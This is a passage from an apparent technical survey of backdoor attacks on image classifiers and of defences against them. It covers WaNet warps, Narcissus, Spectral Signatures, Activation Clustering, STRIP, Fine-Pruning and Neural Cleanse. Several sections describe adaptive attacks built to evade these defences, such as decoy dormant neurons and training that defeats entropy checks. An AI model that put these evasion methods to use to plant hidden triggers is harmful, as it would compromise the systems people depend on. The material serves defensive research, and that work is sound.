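| BadNets patch | correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
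| Blended pattern | correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Turner and colleagues | correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Narcissus | correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

The low scores for Turner's method are consistent with the earlier results, since 25 images is far below the 75 to 300 that it needed. They also show that a computed trigger needs many fewer images. Three photographs are about 2% of an average celebrity's images in PubFig, compared with the 11% or more that Chen and colleagues needed for their glasses trigger.

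The attacker again cannot freely choose the trigger. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 16 during training, but Zeng and colleagues tripled the change, to at most 48, at test time, when they expect less scrutiny. They also showed a version that works on physical objects without this amplification. The basic pattern contains a lot of fine-grained noise that a simple filter can detect, so the attacker has to search only smoother patterns to avoid detection.

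### Bending the picture

An attacker who wants triggered images to pass inspection at test time has to limit the trigger's strength. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, reasoned that people readily notice something added to a picture but often miss a slight distortion of what is already there. Their trigger is a fixed warp that shifts different parts of the picture by small amounts.

To make the warp, they draw a coarse grid $R$ of $k \times k$ random shifts, scale it to an average size $s$, and interpolate smoothly to get a shift for every pixel:

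$$M = \mathrm{clip}\left(\uparrow\left(\frac{R}{\mathrm{mean}|R|} \times s\right)\right)$$

The arrow stands for the interpolation, and "clip" keeps every shifted position inside the image. Each pixel of the warped image takes its colour from the shifted position in the original, which usually lies between pixels, so the program blends the colours of the nearest pixels. Nguyen and Tran used $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, which make the warping almost invisible.

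Their attacker controls the whole training process, as in BadNets, and gives the warped images false labels. With 10% of the training images warped, the CIFAR-10 network classified 94.15% of clean test images correctly and gave the target label to 99.55% of warped ones. The attack also succeeded more than 98% of the time on digits, German traffic signs and faces.

Nguyen and Tran then asked people to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. The testers were wrong on 28.0% of pictures when the trigger was a warp, and on at most 7.7% with patches, blended patterns, stripes or fake reflections. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's full title is too strong, because guessing would give an error rate of 50% and the testers caught 61.4% of the warped pictures. Somebody who isn't looking for tampering would probably catch fewer warped pictures.

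The attack still worked nearly every time when Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images on a screen. But a warp can't be applied to a physical object such as a stop sign, so the attacker has to control the digital image or the display in front of the camera.

### Hidden from people and hidden inside the model

The first WaNet models passed human inspection, but software could easily expose them. Warping an image mixes neighbouring pixels and leaves tiny traces, and the networks had learned to respond to those traces instead of the particular warp. This allowed *Neural Cleanse*, a defence that searches a finished model for a small pattern that acts as a trigger, to find one. Nguyen and Tran solved this by applying other, random warps to a further 20% of the training images and keeping their correct labels. The traces then no longer predicted the target label, so the network had to learn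 the chosen warp. The trigger looked the same to people as before.

Other attackers vary the trigger from image to image, so there is no single pattern for a defender to find. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) defines an attack as sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers. It uses a network trained to hide text in images to encode a short string, such as the name of the target class, as faint noise that depends on the image. The attacker has to run this encoder on every image they want misclassified. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) notes that very slight changes hardly produce a backdoor, which limits how faint the noise can be.

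An invisible trigger must still have a large effect on the network's activations. The final layer computes the label from the features it receives, so if the label of a dog picture changes from "dog" to "bird", its features must have changed too. A defender who can read the activations may therefore find that triggered images cluster separately, even when every image has a different trigger. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) tests this approach on sample-specific triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues likewise found a consistent trigger direction in the activations for both warps and stickers. To hide the trigger in the activations, the attacker would have to make the features of a triggered dog resemble those of a real bird, which usually requires control of the training and not just of some images.

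Correct labels also help hide an attack from people who review the training set. WaNet's poisoned images look natural but have false labels, so they would fail such a review. Turner's images would pass it, but his full-strength pattern is easy to see at test time.

### Triggers for a thousand classes

Most backdoors have one target class. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, planted a separate faint trigger for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. They achieved an average success rate of up to 91.3% at a poisoning rate as low as 0.16%, which is about two poisoned images per target, since ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class.

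So few poisoned images are enough because the triggers for different classes are related. Lin and colleagues used a pre-trained classifier to give every class a 50-digit binary code, with similar codes for similar classes. A second network computed all the triggers together, passing information between neighbouring classes, so that poisoned images for one class also help the attack on similar classes.

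Their limit on visibility is numerical. They required a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, where

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared change}}\right)$$

At 30 decibels a pixel typically changes by about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, close to the usual limit for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues also trained their triggers to fool an untampered classifier, as adversarial examples do, so part of the success rate may come from the patterns themselves and not from the poisoning. The attacker must also relabel the poisoned images, so the same review that catches a BadNets image could catch them.

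### When faint triggers fail

Some developers now enlarge small training sets with pictures from image generators. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label triggers work much less well when the attacker adds them to generated pictures. Their explanation, close to Turner's, is that the content of generated pictures remains easier to recognise after the trigger is added, so the network relies less on the trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet with the trigger in place, a clean network gave the correct label a probability of 0.33 for natural photographs and 0.45 for generated ones.

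Xiang and colleagues instead inserted the trigger during generation by rescaling and shifting the list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture. This raised the success rate by 46.43% on average, but the attacker must control the image generator and have a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's network. Their explanation is also less convincing for a second dataset, of pets, where the original measure rose only from 0.29 to 0.30.

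Ordinary file compression is a more common obstacle. Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and many faint triggers are in that detail. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found that such attacks succeed less often as compression increases, and that removing the fine detail from triggered test images has a similar effect. They consider clean-label triggers especially fragile. Many earlier experiments fed the poisoned pixels straight into training, so their success rates may be too high for datasets that people store and download as compressed files.

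Conspicuous triggers can still work after much heavier image degradation. When Liu and colleagues reduced each colour channel to a single bit, the success rate of their VGG-Face trojan on the original faces rose from 83.65% to 96.65%, while clean accuracy fell from 71.75% to 30.4%.

Li and colleagues also found two ways around the problem. Some compression programs let the user decide which regions of a picture keep more detail. An attacker can use this to preserve an existing trigger, although that works only with newer compression programs based on neural networks. The attacker can also use the uneven distribution of detail as the trigger, which works with traditional formats too. The files open normally in standard software. The second method requires the attacker to compress the clean images as well as the poisoned ones, because the classifier learns the difference between them. Someone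 who publishes a whole dataset can do this, but someone who contributes a few pictures cannot, because the dataset's owner will compress them along with everybody else's.

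## Searching for poisoned images in training sets and at run time

The owner of a training set can search it for poisoned images, unlike someone who downloads only a finished model. Comparing pixels is rarely enough to find them, as the failed filter in the face recognition attack showed. Two methods published in 2018 therefore train a network on the suspect data and use its activations to look for the poisoned images.

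### Spectral Signatures

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes that contain one grey pixel and have the label "bird". The pixel hardly changes the picture, but it predicts the label perfectly, so training strengthens the network's response to it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this response to find the poisoned images:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect set.
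2. Take all the images with one label and record each image's features $a(x_i)$ from a late layer.
3. Subtract the class's average features $\bar{a}$ from each image's features.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction: $\tau_i = \left((a(x_i) - \bar{a}) \cdot v\right)^2$.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

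Real feature vectors have dozens or hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Ten images are labelled "bird", and two of them are poisoned. The average feature vector of all ten is (2, 5).

| Images | Features | After subtracting the average | Squared distance from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary birds | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| An unusual bird | (1, 9) | (−1, 4) | 17 | 1 |
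| Another unusual bird | (1, 1) | (−1, −4) | 17 | 1 |
| Two poisoned planes | (6, 5) | (4, 0) | 16 | 16 |

The squares of the horizontal values add up to 40 and those of the vertical values to 32, so $v$ is the horizontal direction. A filter that removed the images furthest from the average would start with the two unusual birds. The score uses only horizontal differences and is highest for the planes, because the poisoned images all differ from the rest in the same way.

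Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels and small X and L shapes. In nine of the 16 runs in their main results, the filter removed every poisoned image. In all 16, the attack success rate after retraining was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93.1%. When they applied the same calculation to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

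The filter tended to miss more poisoned images when the network had learned the trigger less well. In the worst run, the backdoor worked on only 74.2% of triggered images before filtering, and 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained afterward. Those were too few to plant the backdoor again, and the success rate after retraining was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network.

The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. The method removes one and a half times that number from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker targeted. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of them clean. CIFAR-10 is large enough to lose that many, but a dataset with few examples of each class may not be.

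Tran and colleagues also proved how far apart the two groups must be for the method to work reliably. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. It is enough that

$$\|\mu_c - \mu_p\|_2^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart. At 1%, the required distance rises to about 24.5$\sigma$, so the guarantee is weakest against attackers who use few images.

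### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split the images in each class into two groups instead of ranking them. They reasoned that a network may give a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker the same label for different reasons. The speed-limit sign activates features of speed-limit signs, while the stop sign activates features of stop signs and of the sticker.

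Their method records the last hidden layer's activations, compresses them to ten numbers per image, and groups the images using k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% when clustering the raw pixels.

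K-means also splits a clean class in two, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious group and use it to classify the images left out. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they had in the training set, and poisoned images the label of the class they came from. For handwritten zeros, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues divided the number of images that kept their training label by the number that received the most common other label, and got about 15 for a clean group and 0.01 for a poisoned one.

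Checks that don't require retraining take less computation but are less certain. The poisoned group is usually the smaller one, but some clean classes also split 70 to 30. Measuring how well the two groups separate did not always work either, since one poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09 and some clean classes scored 0.11.

Both methods found nearly all the poisoned images even in classes with a lot of natural variety. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and Tran and colleagues by merging cats and dogs into "pets". The clustering method also makes repair faster. On digits, giving the poisoned images their correct labels and continuing to train took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch.

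A clean dataset can still produce false alarms. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a tool that combines the two methods. Its clustering step flagged at least 466 of 471 poisoned chest X-rays in each of five training runs, and no clean ones. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the tool flagged nothing in three runs but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in the random numbers used for training, so a defender should repeat the test before accusing a contributor.

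### When the two groups overlap

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label separate in feature space. A truck with a false "bird" label tends to meet this condition because it still has the features of a truck. *RPP* (2026), which proposes another filter, measured how well the two older ones detect different attacks:

| Attack | Spectral Signatures: poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Activation Clustering: poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
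|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1% | 5.6% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| Blended pattern | 91.8% | 4.9% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Sample-specific trigger | 45.5% | 4.2% | 51.2% | 7.0% |
| WaNet | 59.6% | 8.8% | 23.1% | 10.6% |
| Narcissus | 12.1% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 26.7% |

The clean-label Narcissus trigger resembles the target class's features, so the network treats a poisoned image of a bird as an especially typical one. Activation Clustering flagged a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. WaNet uses false labels and was still hard to find, so a false label does not guarantee that poisoned images will separate from clean ones.

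*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar result for another attack that keeps labels correct. The test was made easy for the Spectral Signatures defense, since the defender knew which class was poisoned and could flag 135 images to find the 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the defense still found none of them, because their features lay among those of the clean images.

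### Triggers and natural features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can work without some assumption of this kind. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Cats in hats are plausible pictures, and nothing in them shows that the hat is part of an attack. An attacker may not even need to change the training set. With ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can produce the label "tennis ball", just as a backdoor trigger would.

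The argument relies on examples and is not a formal proof of impossibility, but it is convincing about what the images alone can reveal. A record of who contributed the cats in hats might still reveal the attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found supporting evidence in networks that nobody had attacked. These networks also respond to some patterns as if they were triggers, and Activation Clustering could not distinguish sets containing such patterns from sets of clean images.

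Every filter therefore depends on what its designers assume about the attack. Aseervatham and colleagues, for example, assume a small trigger that is the same in every poisoned image. They train a very simple network that learns little besides the trigger, then look for pixels that strongly affect the label but barely vary across the 20 images the network classifies most confidently. The method does not need poisoned and clean images to form separate groups in feature space, but attacks that warp the image or use a different trigger for each one violate its assumption.

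Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output for the given label on images with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ training images have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if one more training image containing it makes the network noticeably better at recognising it, as happens with a rare dog breed but hardly at all with sky. A trigger should be strong, because a few images are enough to teach it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

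The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image affects the network's output on every other image. Training on one poisoned image strengthens the network's response to the others, because they all contain the same trigger. The researchers then searched for groups of images with unusually strong mutual effects and removed the 10% of images that appeared in such groups most often, or 20% in one experiment with many poisoned images.

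In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, networks retrained after this filtering classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 3 points. Spectral Signatures left several backdoors almost intact, and Activation Clustering did little against any of the four attacks with false labels. In RPP, however, Activation Clustering had a 97.8% detection rate for BadNets, so its success seems to depend heavily on the network and the details of the attack.

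Another filter, which assumes that poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better than the new filter in six of the eight experiments. It did worse in the other two, where the labels were correct and the attacker had made no adversarial changes to the images. The new filter also takes a great deal of computation, since estimating the effects required training 100,000 networks per experiment.

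The assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5% of the training set poisoned. Each network trained on a random half of the data, which contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead fixed the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed it by checking against the known poisoned images, which a real defender could not do.

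### STRIP and the entropy of blended images

A customer who receives only a finished model cannot search the training set but can check each image as it arrives. Some run-time filters examine the region that a saliency map highlights, and NNoculation compares the predictions of two models. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images.

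They exploit the fact that most triggers work on any picture. Someone who blends an ordinary picture of a dog with a picture of a truck leaves the network with mixed evidence. If the dog carries a strong trigger, the network will probably still return the target label, and it will do so with a different picture in place of the truck. STRIP blends each incoming image with $N$ clean ones and calculates the average entropy of the network's predictions:

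$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for the $n$th blended image. If the trigger gives the target class a probability near 1 for every blended image, the entropy is near 0 bits. If all ten classes are equally likely for every one, the entropy reaches its maximum of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits.

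The formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blended image separately, although Gao and colleagues describe it as measuring how much the predicted labels vary. A network that confidently answered "truck" for one blend and "cat" for the next would score 0 bits, even though its labels changed. The method therefore relies on blending to make the network unsure, and the effect of blending varied between datasets. Clean images averaged 0.97 bits in one CIFAR-10 test, but only about 0.2 bits on handwritten digits.

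A threshold on the entropy leads to two kinds of error. The false rejection rate is the share of clean images that the filter flags as triggered, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images that it lets through. The defender can set the false rejection rate using only clean images. For the network that averaged 0.97 bits on clean CIFAR-10 images, a threshold of 0.28 bits gives a false rejection rate of about 1%.

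At that rate, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each of the tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It also worked when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty covering the whole picture. With a 1% false rejection rate, it missed 1.85% of handwritten digits marked with a small square, although Gao and colleagues write that false acceptance always stayed below 1% at that setting. Reducing the misses to 0.75% meant rejecting 3% of clean images. The delay is small, since ten blends were enough for traffic signs and checking them took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the classification itself.

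An all-to-all backdoor, like the one in BadNets that makes the network label each digit as the next one, removes the difference between clean and triggered images that STRIP uses for detection. The label still depends on the object in the picture, so blending in another object raises the entropy of the network's predictions, just as it does with a clean image. Gao and colleagues did not test this attack, but they tested a related one in which the trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They found that the entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but concluded that a defender with no triggered examples could not reliably separate them.

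Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which trains the network to give random labels to blends of triggered and clean images. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropy no longer separated triggered images from clean ones. The attack could still be detected because it raised the entropy of clean images above 3 bits, close to the maximum. An attacker who aimed for ordinary entropy values might avoid detection, but they did not test this.

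### Removing the trigger from incoming images

STRIP can reject a triggered image but cannot recover its correct label. *SemPurify* (2026) distinguishes this kind of detection from purification, which tries to remove the trigger. It notes that many defences of both kinds need clean data that a user of an online service may not have.

*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) uses only the model's predicted labels and no clean images from its task. It shrinks the incoming image, then enlarges it with a ready-made network that fills in plausible detail. Shrinking damages the trigger, and the enlarging network is unlikely to reconstruct it. If the label changes, the defence keeps the new one. If not, it filters out one band of coarse or fine detail at a time and checks the label again. It treats an image whose label never changes as clean and passes it through unaltered.

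Resizing and filtering the images reduced the average success rate across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 7.2%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 88.2%. Filtering matters for triggers that cover the whole image. In a test on 1,000 images, a striped trigger still worked 95% of the time after resizing alone, and 23% of the time after both steps.

The results were worse on other data. On German traffic signs, the BadNets trigger still worked 54.4% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, average clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4%. One likely reason is that the defence treats any change of label as a sign of a trigger, so when the model misreads a clean image after resizing, the defence replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Miah and Bi did not test an attacker who trains the backdoor to survive resizing.

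*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a defence that tries to alter only the suspicious part of an image. It is designed for CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. The defence masks one cell of the image at a time and looks for cells whose masking changes the embedding unusually strongly. A second program outlines the objects there, and a third paints over those whose removal most weakens the match between the image and its predicted captions. The user needs access to the embeddings, so a service that returns only labels is not enough. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success rates as low as 1.05% and clean accuracy of up to 86.34%, but these are best cases and may come from different experiments.

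## Inspecting and repairing a finished model

Filters that check incoming images leave the backdoor in the network. A user who has downloaded the whole model can also read and change its weights, and needs only some clean images to do so usefully. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to remove backdoors without first checking whether the network had one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the trigger before trying to remove the backdoor.

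### Removing dormant neurons

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in backdoored networks for face and speech recognition. A defender can find such neurons without knowing anything about the trigger, because they are almost inactive on clean images. In a method called pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.

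The first neurons pruned respond to nothing, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them stops the backdoor from working. After that, pruning removes neurons needed to classify clean images, and accuracy falls. The defender cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger, so can only use the fall in clean accuracy to decide when to stop. In the three networks tested, the backdoor failed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. Stopping when clean accuracy had dropped by about 4% cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

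An attacker can defeat pruning by planning for it. Liu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack in which the attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the same neurons have to handle both ordinary faces and the trigger. The user has fixed the architecture, so the attacker then restores the pruned neurons and lowers their biases to keep them dormant. The defender's pruning removes these restored neurons first. On the face network, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

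Fine-tuning, or retraining briefly on clean images, has a different weakness, which is that it does not affect neurons that stay inactive on clean images, as with the Swedish traffic signs. This does not explain why fine-tuning completely removed the face backdoor. Perhaps the trigger neurons in that network also responded a little to clean faces.

Fine-pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes the trigger neurons of an ordinary backdoor, and fine-tuning recovers the lost accuracy. When the attack is adaptive, pruning removes only decoy neurons, but the backdoor is then in neurons that clean images activate, which fine-tuning can change.

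| Network and attack | Attack success, no defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before / after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% / 97.8% |
| Faces, adaptive | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4% / 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0% / 98.8% |
| Speech, adaptive | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8% / 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9% / 87.3% |
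| Traffic signs, adaptive | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0% / 87.4% |

The face backdoor used the sunglasses trigger from Chen and colleagues. The speech network recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it report the next digit up. For the traffic signs, any wrong label counted as a success, so Liu and colleagues measured the relative loss of accuracy:

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered signs}}{\text{accuracy on clean signs}}$$

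A score of 28.8% therefore means the repaired network classified about 62% of the stickered signs correctly. The honestly trained network in *BadNets* would score about 9% on this measure, so fine-pruning seems to have left part of the traffic-sign backdoor in place.

Against the adaptive attack, fine-tuning alone worked as well as fine-pruning on faces, but on speech it left the attack with a 52% success rate. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that the two methods work equally well. Fine-pruning required only a few minutes of retraining.

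Fine-pruning is not guaranteed to work, because an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning on clean images never removes the backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, since enough noise would amount to training from scratch. The method also requires a network with spare neurons. When Wang, Yao and colleagues applied it to a classifier of German traffic signs, accuracy dropped rapidly.

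### Searching for the trigger

Because adversarial patches work even on untampered networks, *Neural Cleanse* relies on the size of the pattern it finds. Let $\delta_t$ be the smallest change that makes the network assign images of every other class to class $t$. If $t$ is the target of a backdoor with a trigger of size $|T|$, then

$$\delta_t \leq |T| \ll \delta_i \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

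The first inequality holds because the trigger is one such change. The second depends on the assumption that the attacker has kept the trigger small and that the other classes have no such shortcut.

To estimate these sizes, the method describes a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours, and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Applying them to an image $x$ gives

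$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, a value of 1 replaces it, and values in between blend the two colours. Gradient descent can adjust such a mask gradually, which it could not do if every value had to be 0 or 1. For each class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x'), t\right) + \lambda |m|$$

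over the clean images $X$. The first term rewards a pattern that produces label $t$. The second penalises the sum of the mask values, $|m|$, which is 16 for a solid patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Without this penalty, the search could simply cover the whole picture with one of class $t$. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

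Running the search once per class gives one mask size $s_t$ for each class. To find out whether any is suspiciously small, the defender takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. Each class receives the score

$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class counts as a backdoor target if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

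Suppose a network with ten classes gives mask sizes of 95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 92, 20, 101 and 97. The median is 98. The sizes differ from it by 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 78, 3 and 1, and the median of these differences is 5. The class with a mask of 20 scores $78/(1.4826 \times 5) \approx 10.5$, far above the threshold. The next smallest mask, 88, scores 1.3. If the score used the mean and standard deviation instead, the class with the mask of 20 would score only about 2.9, because its small mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

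Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four by the BadNets method, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. These four recognised digits, German traffic signs and two sets of faces. The other two were VGG-Face models with the trojan that its inventors had derived from the network's own neurons. The attacker's target class scored above 3 in all six networks, while no class in the untampered versions reached 2. In the backdoored networks, the test also wrongly flagged 23 of 1,283 people in one face model and one person in a trojaned model. Six networks are too few to estimate how often the method would miss a backdoor or flag a clean model.

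In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the attacker's and was slightly or much smaller. On digits, its mask had a size of 12 instead of 16. In the trojaned models, the recovered trigger appeared elsewhere in the picture, and in one model its size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's. The search finds the smallest pattern that works, which need not be the one the attacker uses.

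The search has to be repeated for every class. For the model with 1,283 people, it took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in total. The ranking of the classes settled after about ten steps, so Wang, Yao and colleagues stopped the search early for most people and completed it only for the 100 most suspicious and 100 random ones. This reduced the total time to 1.3 hours.

### Unlearning the recovered trigger

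A defender who has a working trigger can train the network to ignore it. Wang, Yao and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained for one epoch. The trigger then no longer caused the network to predict the target class. They also retrained on clean images alone to see how much the recovered trigger contributed to the repair.

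| Network | Attack success before | After unlearning | After retraining on clean images only | Clean accuracy before / after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% / 97.69% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% / 92.91% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% / 97.90% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% / 97.38% |
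| VGG-Face, square trojan | 99.90% | 3.70% | 10.91% | 70.80% / 79.20% |
| VGG-Face, watermark trojan | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.40% / 78.80% |

For the BadNets models, nearly all of the repair's effect came from the recovered trigger. The trojans were easier to remove, probably because the attack depends on a few neurons that ordinary retraining soon disturbs. Repairing classes that the test had wrongly flagged reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%, so a false alarm does little harm if the defender repairs the model instead of discarding it.

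These repairs used more data than many people who download a model have. Wang, Yao and colleagues used 10% of the training set, about 37,600 images, to repair the face model that recognizes 1,283 people, and the whole training set to repair the one that recognizes 65. Detection needed less data and worked with half of the test images.

The recovered trigger can also show which neurons to prune. This worked on the BadNets models but was misleading on the trojan with the square. With 30% of the neurons in one layer removed, the recovered trigger succeeded only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested with the recovered trigger would have wrongly concluded that the repair worked.

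### Large triggers and many targets

*Neural Cleanse* works best when a network has one small trigger that sends every image to one class. In the ten-class example, a backdoor whose smallest working mask was size 84 would score 1.9 and pass the test. On German traffic signs, detection failed when the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. On a model that recognized 1,283 people's faces, detection still worked when the trigger covered 39% of the picture, because the classes without a backdoor needed larger masks.

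The outlier test also fails when many classes are targets. If five of ten classes have masks of 20 and the other five have masks of 100, the median is 60, every class is 40 away from it, and no class scores above 0.7. On German traffic signs, the test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes each had their own trigger. The search still recovered the triggers, so a cautious defender can skip the test and unlearn the pattern found for every class. When all 43 classes were targets, this reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

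If several triggers lead to the same class, one search finds only one of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions and needed three rounds of search and repair to bring the success rate of every trigger below 5%.

Finding a backdoor that works only on images from one class requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. This search worked for one pair of digits. For a model that recognizes 1,283 people, it would take roughly 1,283 times as long, increasing the time on the same processor from 5.2 hours to about nine months. Veldanda and colleagues later tested Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse against attacks that violate the defenses' assumptions in their work on NNoculation.

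### Searching for warps and filters

A mask and a fixed pattern can describe a sticker, but not a warp that moves different pixels in every picture. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for the trigger in the network's features instead of in the pixels. They found that in backdoored networks, a small group of neurons in the last convolutional layer takes almost the same values for every picture with the trigger.

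Their method, FeatureRE, looks for such a group. Let $a(x)$ be the features of image $x$ in that layer and $g$ the rest of the network. The defender searches for a mask $m$ over the features and a function $G$ that alters pictures:

$$\min_{G,m} \; \mathcal{L}\left(g\left((1-m) \odot a(x) + m \odot t\right), y_t\right)$$

Here $t$ is the average of the masked features over the pictures that $G$ has altered. $G$ is a small neural network that may change the whole picture, but only slightly, and its pictures must all produce similar values for the masked features. By default the mask covers at most 5% of the features. If fixing the masked features at $t$ produces the target label more than 80% of the time, the defender treats the model as backdoored. This rule doesn't compare classes, so it can also work when every class is a target. In a test with ten all-to-all backdoored models and ten clean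 ones, FeatureRE misclassified one model in each group.

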